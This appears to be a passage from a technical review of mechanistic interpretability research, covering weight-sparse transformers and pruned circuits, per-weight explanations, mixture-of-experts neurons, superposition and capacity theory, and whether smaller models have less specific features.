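Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values because this gave smaller circuits, but concedes that averages might have given more faithful ones. Using averages would also have made the circuits larger, with around 100 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training works.

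The 16-fold difference compares the smallest sets of nodes that can be made to solve a task, not directly how many nodes each model uses. Gao and colleagues have better evidence for the string circuit than its size. They checked the role of its nodes by changing the nodes' activations, but they did this for only a few circuits.

### What can one say about a single weight?

Pruning starts from a task, and a weight may do something else on the rest of the text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked instead whether one short description can say when a weight matters anywhere in the training distribution. They tested the Python model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on short stories, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. In the two sparse models, 98 to 99% of the weights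 are zero. The researchers sampled non-zero weights from the MLPs and did the following for each:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change at every token.
2. Collect the positions that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. Show these to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and ask for a short Python function that returns "true" where the weight matters. Repeat to get 100 candidates.
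4. Score every candidate and keep the best.

The score depends on what happens when the weight is present only where the function is true:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the function is true − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

The inverse is measured the same way as recovery, except that the weight is present only where the function is false. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a weight passes if its score is at least 0.75.

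Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. If keeping the weight only where the function is true gives a loss of 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the function is false gives a loss of 2.3409, the inverse is 0.1. The score is then 0.9, and the weight passes.

Most of a weight's effect is on the prediction at the same position, so recovery and inverse usually add up to nearly 1, and checking both adds little. A function that is true everywhere would get a perfect score without describing anything, so the researchers also reject any function that is true at more than half of all positions.

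A function might also fit quirks of the text from which it came. The researchers therefore scored each one again on new text, and then on ten further samples. They counted a weight as robust only if its average score on those ten was high enough and clearly above what an uninformative function would get. The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed:

| Model | Original text | New text | Robust over ten samples |
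|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives another range for the sparse models, 12 to 31%, which matches none of these columns. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, in line with the test on new text. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the functions, but the order of the four models stayed the same with all four language models that the researchers tried.

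In the sparse models, most non-zero weights still have no short description that passes. The functions may be unable to express some of these weights. Most functions look up only the current token, and few use tokens more than two or three positions away. One weight in the string circuit keeps the model from predicting a closing mark too early. Its best score was −0.98 with functions that could use only the current token, and 0.83 with functions that could look back eight tokens.

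Descriptions of individual weights, where they exist, can be more specific than descriptions of neurons. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. The descriptions of these weights include one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In the sparse story model, a neuron for verbs of speech has some input weights that raise its activation on words like "whispered" and others that lower it on verbs of thinking, such as "believed". A neuron with a single meaning can therefore depend on weights with several functions.

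The figures for the dense models may be low because each weight serves many unrelated purposes, or because each does too little by itself to have a measurable purpose. In the sample from Pythia-70M, no single weight changed the loss by as much as 0.0001. In the sparse models a fair number did, and about a quarter of those passed the robust test. The study therefore shows that single weights are a poor unit for explaining dense models, but not that groups of weights would be equally poor.

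### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

Another method leaves the weights dense and limits how many neurons are active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on simple children's stories. In their main model, each MLP has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight largest activations for each token.

To test the neurons, a language model described 100 of them from the texts that activate them most, then used each description to sort 20 new examples into active and inactive. Accuracy was 87% for the sparse model, 67% for a dense model of the same width, and 61% for a narrower dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%. The dense model of the same width had as many neurons as the sparse one, so the gain must come mostly from the limit on activity.

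This kind of sparsity may also reduce performance less. Across 35 models, the loss followed a simple formula based on MLP width and the number of active neurons. According to that formula, an MLP with eight active neurons must be about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to reach the same loss. The models are tiny, and the formula may not hold for large ones.

The team then trained an ordinary MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the ordinary MLP mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Two networks can therefore compute nearly the same function even if neurons mostly have a single meaning in one and many meanings in the other.

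### Mixture-of-experts models

The sparse models discussed so far are experimental, but mixture-of-experts models are widely used. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compares the neurons inside the experts of these models with those in the MLPs of dense models. The study covers 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech, natural languages and elements of computer code.

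For each concept, the researchers picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a linear probe on those neurons alone. They repeated this for every layer and every expert, with k from 1 to 64, and reported the best result. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and is 1 for a perfect probe.

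One neuron was often enough for a nearly perfect score in the experts, but it did much worse in dense models, where scores improved as k grew. Parameter count alone does not explain the gap. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion.

However, the procedure gives the experts some advantages. A layer with 64 experts has 64 chances to produce the best probe, while a dense layer has one. The researchers also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, so the routing had already partly sorted the tokens. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a probe that always predicts that the concept is present gets an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron. The test samples start out balanced, but unless they are rebalanced after routing, a high score for a single neuron may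 partly reflect the router.

Testing an expert's neurons only on routed tokens is defensible, because the expert never processes any others, but the result then describes the neuron and the router together. A neuron that would respond to both LaTeX brackets and poetry looks monosemantic if its expert never receives poetry. A probe that performs well also shows only that a neuron responds to the concept, which doesn't rule out that the neuron responds to other concepts too.

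Herbst and colleagues found that single-neuron probes worked better in models with sparser routing. The probes did worse in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts per token, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of routing.

Toy models allow more control than full language models. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) extended the toy model of Elhage and colleagues by dividing its dimensions among experts and letting a router choose which experts to use. They measure superposition by the number of features per dimension. For a dense model, this is the sum of the squared lengths of all feature vectors divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means superposition, so five features of length one in two dimensions, which give 2.5,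 are in superposition.

With 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, the dense model had the most features per dimension. The number fell as the dimensions were split among 4, 10 and then 20 experts. One reason is that features in different experts don't interfere if the model uses only one expert at a time. The experts also had less room for superposition. The dense model reconstructed the features more accurately, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

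Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that a lower share of active experts makes features more monosemantic. They use "monosemantic" to mean less superposed, whether or not the features line up with neurons. Their experiments don't quite isolate the effect of the share of active experts. In the comparison with 100 features, that share stays between 20% and 25% while the number of experts grows. In smaller experiments with one active expert, the share falls from 100% to 50% and 33%, but the total number of dimensions grows at the same time. The results support the view that dividing a model into experts reduces superposition, but they don't show which aspect of the division is responsible.

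### Does any of this apply to dense models?

The size of the circuit that pruning finds depends on the axes, because pruning can remove only single neurons, channels and entries of the residual stream. For example, a neuron in a sparse model might read one entry of a four-entry residual stream, with weights 1, 0, 0 and 0. After a rotation like the one in the four-neuron example at the start, the same neuron needs weights of ½, ½, ½ and ½, so one edge becomes four even though the computation is the same. In a stream with 2,048 entries, one edge could become 2,048. Pruning could therefore find a circuit 16 times larger in a dense model than in a sparse one, even if the dense model's computation were just as simple along other directions, such as the singular directions of its heads.

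The neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues indicate that even the original axes may do better than the pruning results suggest. There may also be a better basis that current tools miss. Korznikov and colleagues could test this in their sparse model because its correct directions are known. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one MLP, giving each the correct number of total and active latents. On average, the latent closest to a neuron's true output direction had a cosine similarity to it of 0.47 for the SAE and 0.71 for the transcoder. Failing to find small circuits with SAE latents is therefore weak evidence that a dense model has none.

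A sparse model may also solve a task differently from a dense one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained one transformer design at several levels of sparsity to predict the next step in short logical proofs. Circuits from the dense version and from a version with 75% of its weights at zero shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than a random selection would. The ten most important attention heads overlapped much more when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but this overlap fell sharply with random tie-breaking.

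The two models could use the same method despite their low overlap, because separately trained networks can give the same job to different heads, just as two SAEs can learn the same latent at different indices. Comparing two dense models trained from different random seeds would show how much overlap to expect. A model with 75% of its weights at zero is also much less sparse than one with 99.9%.

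There is some behavioural evidence that sparse and dense models work alike. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models agree on which tokens are hard to predict about as much as two dense models with different seeds do. They also ran a more specific test using their circuit for nested lists, which determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text so far. If the signal is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, a nested list with two brackets in 40 tokens gives the same average, 0.05, as a flat list with one bracket in 20 tokens. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

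A circuit in a sparse model therefore led to a correct prediction about dense models. Still, many methods of counting brackets might fail on long lists, so a shared error is only moderate evidence for a shared mechanism. Most of the sparse models are small and trained on narrow text, so their circuits may not resemble those of large models.

### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connected the two with "bridges" before every attention module and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activation into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards the sparse model when a run that starts in one model and finishes in the other matches the dense model's predictions.

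A change to one entry of the sparse model's residual stream then corresponds to a direction in the dense model, usually spread over many entries. The team tried this with two pairs of prompts in a four-layer dense model:

- In the sparse model, one entry tracks the type of quotation mark. The team gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark and added the change that corresponds to a single one. The probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply.
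- Another entry tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, as after "while True". Adding the corresponding change after "return True" made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker.

The bridges partly address the objection about axes, because they supply directions in the dense model instead of relying on its neurons. The steering results show that at least two of these directions affect the output as expected. The bridges also limit how differently the two models can compute. If the translation were perfect before every module, the results of each step would have to match, and the models could differ only in how a single module carries out its step.

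But the translation is not perfect, and the team chose both entries by hand. Steering shows only that a direction is enough to change the output, as with the vectors for occupational roles. The dense model might normally use other directions as well to determine the type of quotation mark. Because training pushes the sparse model to imitate the dense one, a match between them can't show that sparse models learn the same methods independently.

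A stronger test would prune the dense model too, keeping only the directions that correspond to the string circuit and replacing everything else in the dense activations with its average. If the model still closed strings correctly, it would have a small circuit for this task in the bridge's directions, and researchers could compare that circuit's size with the size of the one found among the dense model's own neurons.

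## Do small models have less specific features because they run out of room?

The few comparisons between real models of different sizes don't clearly show whether small models have less specific features. Small models do have less room. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small holds 768 numbers per token, while that of Gemma 2 9B holds 3,584. If every feature needs a direction, a small model would seem to be limited to fewer and broader ones. Toy models support part of this argument, because they show how a network saves space when it has more features than dimensions, but a network can save space without making any direction less specific.

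### How much of a dimension does a feature get?

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* measures room by capacity, the fraction of one dimension that a model gives to a feature. If Wᵢ is the vector that represents feature i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / [(Wᵢ · W₁)² + (Wᵢ · W₂)² + … + (Wᵢ · Wₙ)²]

The sum runs over all n features, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, because every other term in the sum is zero. Each overlap with another feature lowers the capacity, and a feature that the model doesn't represent has a capacity of 0. The capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

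Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, using vectors of length one. If the vectors are 120 degrees apart, each pair has a dot product of −0.5, so every feature gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension. Now suppose feature A has one axis to itself, while B and C point in opposite directions along the other axis. A overlaps with nothing and gets 1. B and C have a dot product of −1, so each gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The total is 2 in both cases, so both arrangements use all the available room but divide it differently.

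The paper proves that whenever a network uses all its room, its features fall into separate blocks, and a feature interferes only with others in its own block. The three vectors at 120 degrees form one block. In the other arrangement, A is one block and B and C form another. If the blocks are small, one can choose axes along which each neuron mixes only a few features, but if there is one large block, each neuron mixes many. Two networks with the same number of features and dimensions can therefore differ a lot in how polysemantic their neurons are.

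### Which features get a whole dimension?

Training tends to allocate capacity as if handing it out in small portions, each to the feature where it reduces the loss most. Once all the capacity is handed out, another portion would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A very important feature already has a whole dimension, and another portion would reduce the loss more than it would for those features, but a feature's capacity can't exceed 1. For a very unimportant feature, even the first portion would reduce the loss less, so it gets none.

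This leads features to share dimensions only if each additional portion of a dimension is worth less than the one before. If each portion is worth more, the feature with the largest share keeps gaining, and features end up with a whole dimension or none. Which case applies depends on how rare the features are. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so a fraction of a dimension provides most of the benefit of a whole one. Common features interfere often unless they have their own dimensions.

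*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* works this out exactly for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where x is the strength of a feature and v is its importance. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the best capacities are

Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with negative results set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. Here k is the average fourth power of a feature's strength, and λ is the number that makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. The rarer the features, the larger k. If a feature is absent except with probability p, and is otherwise positive or negative with a fixed size, k is 1/p. The formula applies when k is above 3. At lower values, the most important features get one dimension each until the dimensions run out, and the rest get nothing.

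Applying this to four features with importances of 10, 3, 2 and 1 gives the following capacities:

| Probability that a feature is present | Dimensions | Importance 10 | Importance 3 | Importance 2 | Importance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

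As the features get rarer, the network represents more of them and divides its second dimension among them more evenly. The larger network in the last row has a third dimension, so the feature of importance 3 no longer has to share, and the two least important features both get much more room.

The five-feature networks of Elhage and colleagues behave similarly. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four features as two opposite pairs, giving each feature a capacity of 1/2, and drops the fifth, least important feature. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon, with a capacity of 2/5 each.

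The most important features do not always get whole dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that when their network has to store six features in three dimensions, a feature can remain in superposition even if it is orders of magnitude more important than the others. They also say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a related toy model to study the effect of size. If a model represents many more features than it has dimensions, typical overlaps between their directions should shrink in proportion to √(1/m), where m is the number of dimensions, so quadrupling m would halve them. The loss in this regime depends mainly on a weighted sum of the squared overlaps, so lack of room would be one reason small models predict text less well.

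### Overlapping, merging and leaving out

None of this says that a small model uses its directions on more prompts. Suppose a large model has one direction for French and one for German, and each is in use on two of ten prompts. A small model without room for both at right angles could do one of three things:

| What the small model does | Directions it has | Prompts using each |
|---|---|---|
| Overlaps the features | French and German, less than 90 degrees apart | 2 of 10 |
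| Merges them | One for "French or German" | 4 of 10 |
| Leaves one out | French only | 2 of 10 |

Only merging makes a direction broader, but overlap can make one look broader if the threshold for counting it as in use is low. If the directions for French and German are 60 degrees apart, a German prompt with a strength of 2 has a dot product of 1 with the French direction. With a threshold of zero, the French direction would count as in use on all four prompts, but with a threshold above 1, it would count only on prompts that contain some French.

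Capacity doesn't distinguish merging from overlap, because the formula squares the dot products. Features B and C in the earlier example get 1/2 each whether they point in opposite directions or the same one. A ReLU can separate them if their directions are opposite, but no later layer can if they share a direction.

The theory also assumes that features occur independently, which leaves little reason to merge them. Merging makes more sense for features that support similar predictions. For example, a model with limited room might use one direction for "French or German", which would at least indicate that the next word is probably not English. The toy models therefore leave out the features most likely to merge.

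Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may noisily simulate larger, sparser ones that have the same features but no interference. If that is right, a small model's features are just as specific as those of the larger network it simulates, only noisier. Running out of room would then make features overlap, and broader features would need another explanation.

A small model's features can also be less specific on average because the model leaves out rare ones. Rare features usually affect the loss less, so a small model will tend to drop them first. Suppose a large model has ten directions, five used on 20% of prompts and five on 1%, so that the average direction is used on 10.5% of prompts. If a small model keeps only the five common directions, its average is 20%, although none of them is broader than its counterpart in the large model. A researcher who compared only the averages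 would conclude that the small model has less specific features, which is true of the set as a whole but not of any single feature.

A small model may also lack a feature because it has too few layers to compute it or was not trained long enough to learn it. A wider residual stream would give the model more room but would not help in either case.

### Polysemanticity by chance

Polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. A network starts training with random weights, so some neurons will happen to be the best starting point for two features. Training then strengthens the connections to both. The paper identifies regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights or activations small) and noise in the neurons as causes.

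If each of 100 features starts on one of 1,000 neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that start on the same neuron is (100 × 99/2)/1,000, or about five, even though at least 900 neurons have no feature. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that a constant fraction of these collisions can survive training. A collision should be most likely to survive if the two features rarely occur together, because sharing a neuron then causes few errors.

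Larger models should have fewer polysemantic neurons whether features share neurons by chance or for lack of room. If they share by chance, going from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons cuts the expected number of collisions from about five to two and a half. Finding fewer polysemantic neurons in larger models would therefore not show that small models had run out of room. Shi and colleagues propose the stricter test of recovering more features from a layer than it has dimensions. That would establish that the features must share dimensions, which a list of polysemantic neurons can't do.

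Comparing independently trained models can also help separate the two explanations, since chance collisions should differ from model to model. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues report that polysemantic features partly transfer across architectures and training regimes, and conclude that superposition in language models is not random. They suggest that features sharing a direction have stable associations in meaning, even if people find these hard to understand. If so, some apparent mixtures of unrelated features may be closer to single merged features.

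### Do larger models keep their directions further apart?

In real models, researchers don't know the full set of features, so they can't compute capacities from the formula. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, looks instead at token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. These lie in the same space as the residual stream, and every model has tens of thousands of them. The method has three steps:

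1. Compute the cosine between every pair of token embeddings.
2. Add two standard deviations to the average cosine. Guha treats the result, ε, as the overlap that the model tolerates between unrelated directions.
3. Estimate how many directions would fit into the space if no two overlapped by more than ε.

For step 3, Guha used an optimiser to push sets of up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible, in spaces with up to 4,096 dimensions, and fitted a formula to the results. In its simplest version, the largest number of directions in d dimensions is

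d × exp(dε²/1.293)

Guha reports that, among models with small ε, wider ones tend to keep their embeddings closer to perpendicular. This greatly reduces the estimated number of directions they can fit. At a width of 8,192, an ε of 0.09 allows about 200 trillion directions, while an ε of 0.05 allows about 240 million. Guha suggests that large models may have no use for more directions, that they may work reliably only with less interference, or that ε may be related to something else that changes with size.

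The trend is less clear within a single model family. The table gives Guha's values and the ε that random directions would have at the same width. The cosine between random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so their ε is 2/√d.

| Model | Width | ε | ε for random directions | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 4.0 × 10⁷ |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,120 | 0.068 | 0.028 | 5.1 × 10⁸ |
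| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 8.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 6.4 × 10⁶ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 4.4 × 10⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 1.2 × 10⁸ |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5,120 | 0.053 | 0.028 | 1.5 × 10⁷ |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 5,120 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 2.9 × 10⁷ |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8,192 | 0.061 | 0.022 | 8.5 × 10⁹ |

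ε does not fall steadily with size in any of these families. It rises in Llama 2, though Guha regards the 70B model as an exception, and it falls and then rises in the other two. The random directions show that greater width alone would make ε fall, yet the largest model in each family exceeds the random value by the largest factor (4.5, 3.1 and 2.8). The embeddings of the largest models therefore seem to overlap more, relative to the room available. Some of this overlap comes from the similar embeddings of related tokens, such as "cat" and "cats", rather than from a lack of room.

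The capacity estimates are very uncertain. For Llama 2 7B, the simple formula gives about 2 billion directions, while the version Guha uses for the final estimates, which has three more fitted constants, gives 40 million. Steps 2 and 3 also define ε differently. Step 2 sets it to the average overlap between embeddings plus two standard deviations, which some pairs exceed, but the formula in step 3 treats it as the largest overlap between any two directions. Guha argues that training must pack directions very efficiently, because a standard bound for random directions allows only 277 in Llama 2 7B, which has 32,000 tokens. But 32,000 random directions at this width have an ε of 0.031 when measured as in step 2, well below the model's 0.065. The apparent efficiency may therefore come from comparing a typical overlap with a maximum.

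Guha says that the estimates describe how many directions could exist, not how many a model uses, and that applying them to features is a hypothesis. A feature's direction in a middle layer may be constrained quite differently from a token's embedding.

The method gives no capacity estimate for most small models. Many have an ε above 0.2, often because the average cosine is far from zero, and Guha marks their capacity as indeterminate. These include Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 270M, and the Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Nearly all of them use the same matrix to embed tokens and to turn the final activation into token scores, and the two roles may require different geometry. TinyLlama 1.1B, one of the few small models with an estimate, has a capacity of about 480,000, which is far lower than for most large models but still more than 200 times its width of 2,048. If the estimate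 is even roughly right, small models face a limit on how many features they can store cleanly rather than a fixed number of slots that fill up.

### Neurons and word forms in models of different sizes

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* examined more directly how features change with model size, using probes on small sets of neurons. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature. But only some features gained a neuron of their own in larger models. Others split into finer features, and many stayed the same or changed with no clear pattern.

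The features that split are the best evidence that small models merge features. The average trend concerns how many neurons a feature is spread over, not how many prompts use it. The paper also infers from the weights that the first quarter of a model's MLP layers use far more superposition than the rest. The shortage of room may therefore vary as much between layers as between models, so comparisons between models should use layers at similar depths.

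One kind of merging appears in models of every size. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may respond to two concepts because the same word expresses both, as "bank" does for rivers and money. When the paper applied standard polysemanticity scores to texts with ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word form. In GPT-2, between 18% and 32% of the active SAE latents in each layer did not distinguish senses of the same word. An SAE with four times as many latents gave almost the same figures, so a lack of room in the dictionary doesn't seem to be the cause.

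The influence of shared word forms appeared in all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. If it were only a way for small models to save room, we would expect it to disappear in the largest one. It could still be weaker there, since appearing in every model doesn't mean it is equally strong in each.

### Single-token latents in GPT-2 and Gemma

If small models had less specific features, they should have fewer of the most specific kinds of latents. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted latents that respond to a single word and its variants. A latent qualified if its top activation was clearly higher than the next, at least 60% of the 20 tokens that activated it most strongly were the same word, and that word was complete.

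The reported share of single-token latents in the dictionary was 1.48% for GPT-2 Small, 0.47% for Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% for Gemma 2 9B. On these figures, smaller models have a larger share of the most specific latents, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had less specific features because they ran out of room.

The GPT-2 figure is probably not comparable with the others. It comes from dividing 364 latents, found across all 12 layers, by the 24,576 latents in one layer's dictionary. The Gemma 2 2B figure can't come from the same calculation, because the paper gives 0.50% for its first layer alone, which is more than the 0.47% for the whole model. If the Gemma figures are averages over layers, the comparable figure for GPT-2 is 0.12%, and the share rises from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 2B instead of falling.

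The comparison between the two Gemma models is sounder. They belong to the same family and use the same tokenizer, and their SAEs come from the same collection and have 16,384 latents per layer. But that gives about 7 latents for every dimension of Gemma 2 2B and fewer than 5 for every dimension of Gemma 2 9B. If the larger model has more features, a dictionary of the same size will cover a smaller share of them, and latents for single words may be among the first to disappear. Cho and colleagues found that the share of single-token latents rises with SAE width.

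A model can also have few single-token latents but many specific ones. A latent for "capital cities" responds to many different tokens but is fairly specific, and features like this may make up a larger share of the total in larger models.

The choice of SAE matters more than the difference in size. The share of single-token latents in Gemma 2 9B was 46 times as high as in Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size with SAEs from another collection. Cho and colleagues think Llama had almost none at least partly because a conversion changed the SAEs' activation values. When they searched for latents whose directions matched token embeddings, they found 2,872 in Llama.

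### Overlap between prompts in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 270M

If small models have broader features, different texts should share more latents in a small model than in a large one. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* found the reverse for different wordings of the same topic, which shared 18.9% of their 20 most active latents in GPT-2 Small and 60.3% in Gemma 2 9B, which has about 70 times as many parameters.

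Other results in the post suggest that this is not because Gemma's latents are generally less specific. Its specialist latents separated their own category from other texts more sharply than GPT-2's did, with an average Cohen's d of 7.2 compared with 5.1. Wordings of a topic had no specialists at all in common in 7 of 19 comparisons for Gemma and 6 of 19 for GPT-2. What differs most is how much all texts have in common. The post also compared the full lists of latent values for pairs of texts:

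| Average cosine between texts | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic, different wording | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Different topics | 0.14 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, even texts about unrelated topics activate largely the same latents at similar strengths, as we would expect if dense latents dominate the comparison. Dense latents also raise the overlap between top-20 lists, and Gemma's SAEs activate a far larger share of their latents on each text than GPT-2's do. Removing dense latents from both models before comparing the lists would show how much of the difference between the models remains.

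The SAEs also come from different sources, and the models differ in training data, tokenizer and depth as well as width. The author is only moderately confident that the findings extend to other models. The comparison is therefore evidence against a simple rule that small models share more, but it isn't evidence that large models do.

Even a reliable increase in sharing might reflect greater ability rather than less specific features. A larger model may be better at recognising that "8-3" and "Eight minus three" mean the same thing, and so use one latent for both. That latent would be active on more prompts than either of two separate ones, but its meaning could be just as precise.

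Exploratory blog posts tested Gemma 3 270M, which is much smaller than Gemma 2 9B, on pairs of prompt sets that were meant to be opposites. In one pair, ten prompts were about abstract topics such as immigration policy, and ten were about concrete things such as limestone. The Jaccard overlap between the latents active on the two sets was about 0.10. The overlap was 0.08 for social and non-social prompts, but nearly 0.3 for positive and negative ones. So a small model can use mostly different latents for different kinds of text.

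Part of the separation between abstract and concrete prompts came from their wording. The abstract prompts began with phrases like "A nuance of the debate over", while the concrete ones asked about components or molecules. With the same topics in neutral frames, such as "Tell me about limestone", the overlap rose to between 0.17 and 0.24. It was 0.15 for the bare words and 0.33 for Wikipedia sentences that contained them. About 30% of the latents that consistently favoured either abstract or concrete topics seemed to reflect accidents of the word list, such as how many of the words contained the letter m.

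These posts can't show whether small models differ from large ones, because nobody gave the same prompts to a larger model. Their overlap of 0.10 isn't comparable to the 60.3% for Gemma 2 9B, because the first figure compares all the latents active on opposed topics and the second compares the 20 most active latents on the same topic. The posts also use small samples and include no ablations to show that the latents affect what the model does.

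### What would a controlled test look like?

A proper test would use one family of models, such as Pythia, whose members were trained on the same text and range from tens of millions to billions of parameters. The SAEs would need the same design and training data across models, and each model would need several SAEs with different random seeds. Multiple seeds matter because two SAEs agree more often in smaller settings, so a single dictionary may represent a small model better than a large one.

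No single way of matching SAEs across model sizes is correct. Using the same number of latents gives the larger model less coverage, while using the same number per dimension gives it a larger dictionary and, through feature splitting, narrower latents. Researchers would have to try both and check whether the conclusion changes. They would also have to try more than one way of setting the number of active latents, since keeping it equal may leave one model with a much larger reconstruction error.

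The test should also include untrained models of each size. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions with random weights. In many settings, the usual quality metrics and automatic explanation scores were similar for both. If a measure of specificity changes with size in untrained models too, the change can't be due to how training allocates room among features.

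Comparing averages would not be enough, because overlapping, merging and leaving out features affect them differently. It would be better to start with pairs of related features that the largest model clearly separates, such as French and German, and follow each pair down to the smallest model. For each size, one could train a probe for French and another for German:

- If both probes work but their directions are closer together than in the large model, the small model overlaps the features.
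- If a probe can detect that a text is in one of the two languages but no probe can tell which, the small model has merged them.
- If one language is detectable and the other is not, the small model has left a feature out.

The probes would need testing on new texts that share little vocabulary with their training texts, since otherwise they could distinguish French from German by single words. Ablating the directions would show whether the model uses them.

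A small model that uses one feature for both French and German may do so because it never learned the difference, rather than because it ran out of room. To test whether room is the cause, researchers would have to train models that differ only in the width of the residual stream, keeping the number of layers and attention heads, the size of the MLPs and the training text the same. Lack of room would be the likely explanation if merged features separated as the stream got wider, but not if they separated only with more layers or longer training.

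## Can a broadly shared direction be monosemantic?

If a small model merges French and German into one direction, the direction becomes broader, but "French or German" may still be a single meaning. Directions that track position in a sentence are clearer examples of directions that are both broad and precise. Monosemanticity scores can miss such cases because several of them tend to be higher for directions with narrow meanings.

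### Does the activating text fit the description?

One way to test whether a latent has a single meaning is to describe it in words and check whether the text that activates it fits the description. Templeton and colleagues rated this fit from 0 to 3, mainly for four latents chosen for their straightforward meanings. They also rated random latents and found them significantly more specific than random neurons from the previous layer.

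The rating depends on the description as much as on the latent. "A piece of text" fits every example that activates any latent, so a vague enough description always gets the highest rating. To rule this out, one also has to check whether the description fits text where the latent is inactive.

The team made such checks for a latent that responds to a misspelt variable name in Python. It is also active on similar bugs in two other programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, but not on typos in English prose. The accurate label is therefore "errors in code", not "typos" or "Python". Steering results supported this label. When the researchers raised the latent on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted what the code would have printed without the bug. The latent therefore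 has a single meaning, even though the texts that activate it have few words in common.

These tests concern specificity, or whether the concept is present when the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring sensitivity, or whether the latent is active when the concept is present. A monosemantic latent may miss some instances of its concept, so the latent for code errors can be monosemantic even if, as the team suspects, many other latents represent other kinds of errors.

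### Five descriptions instead of one

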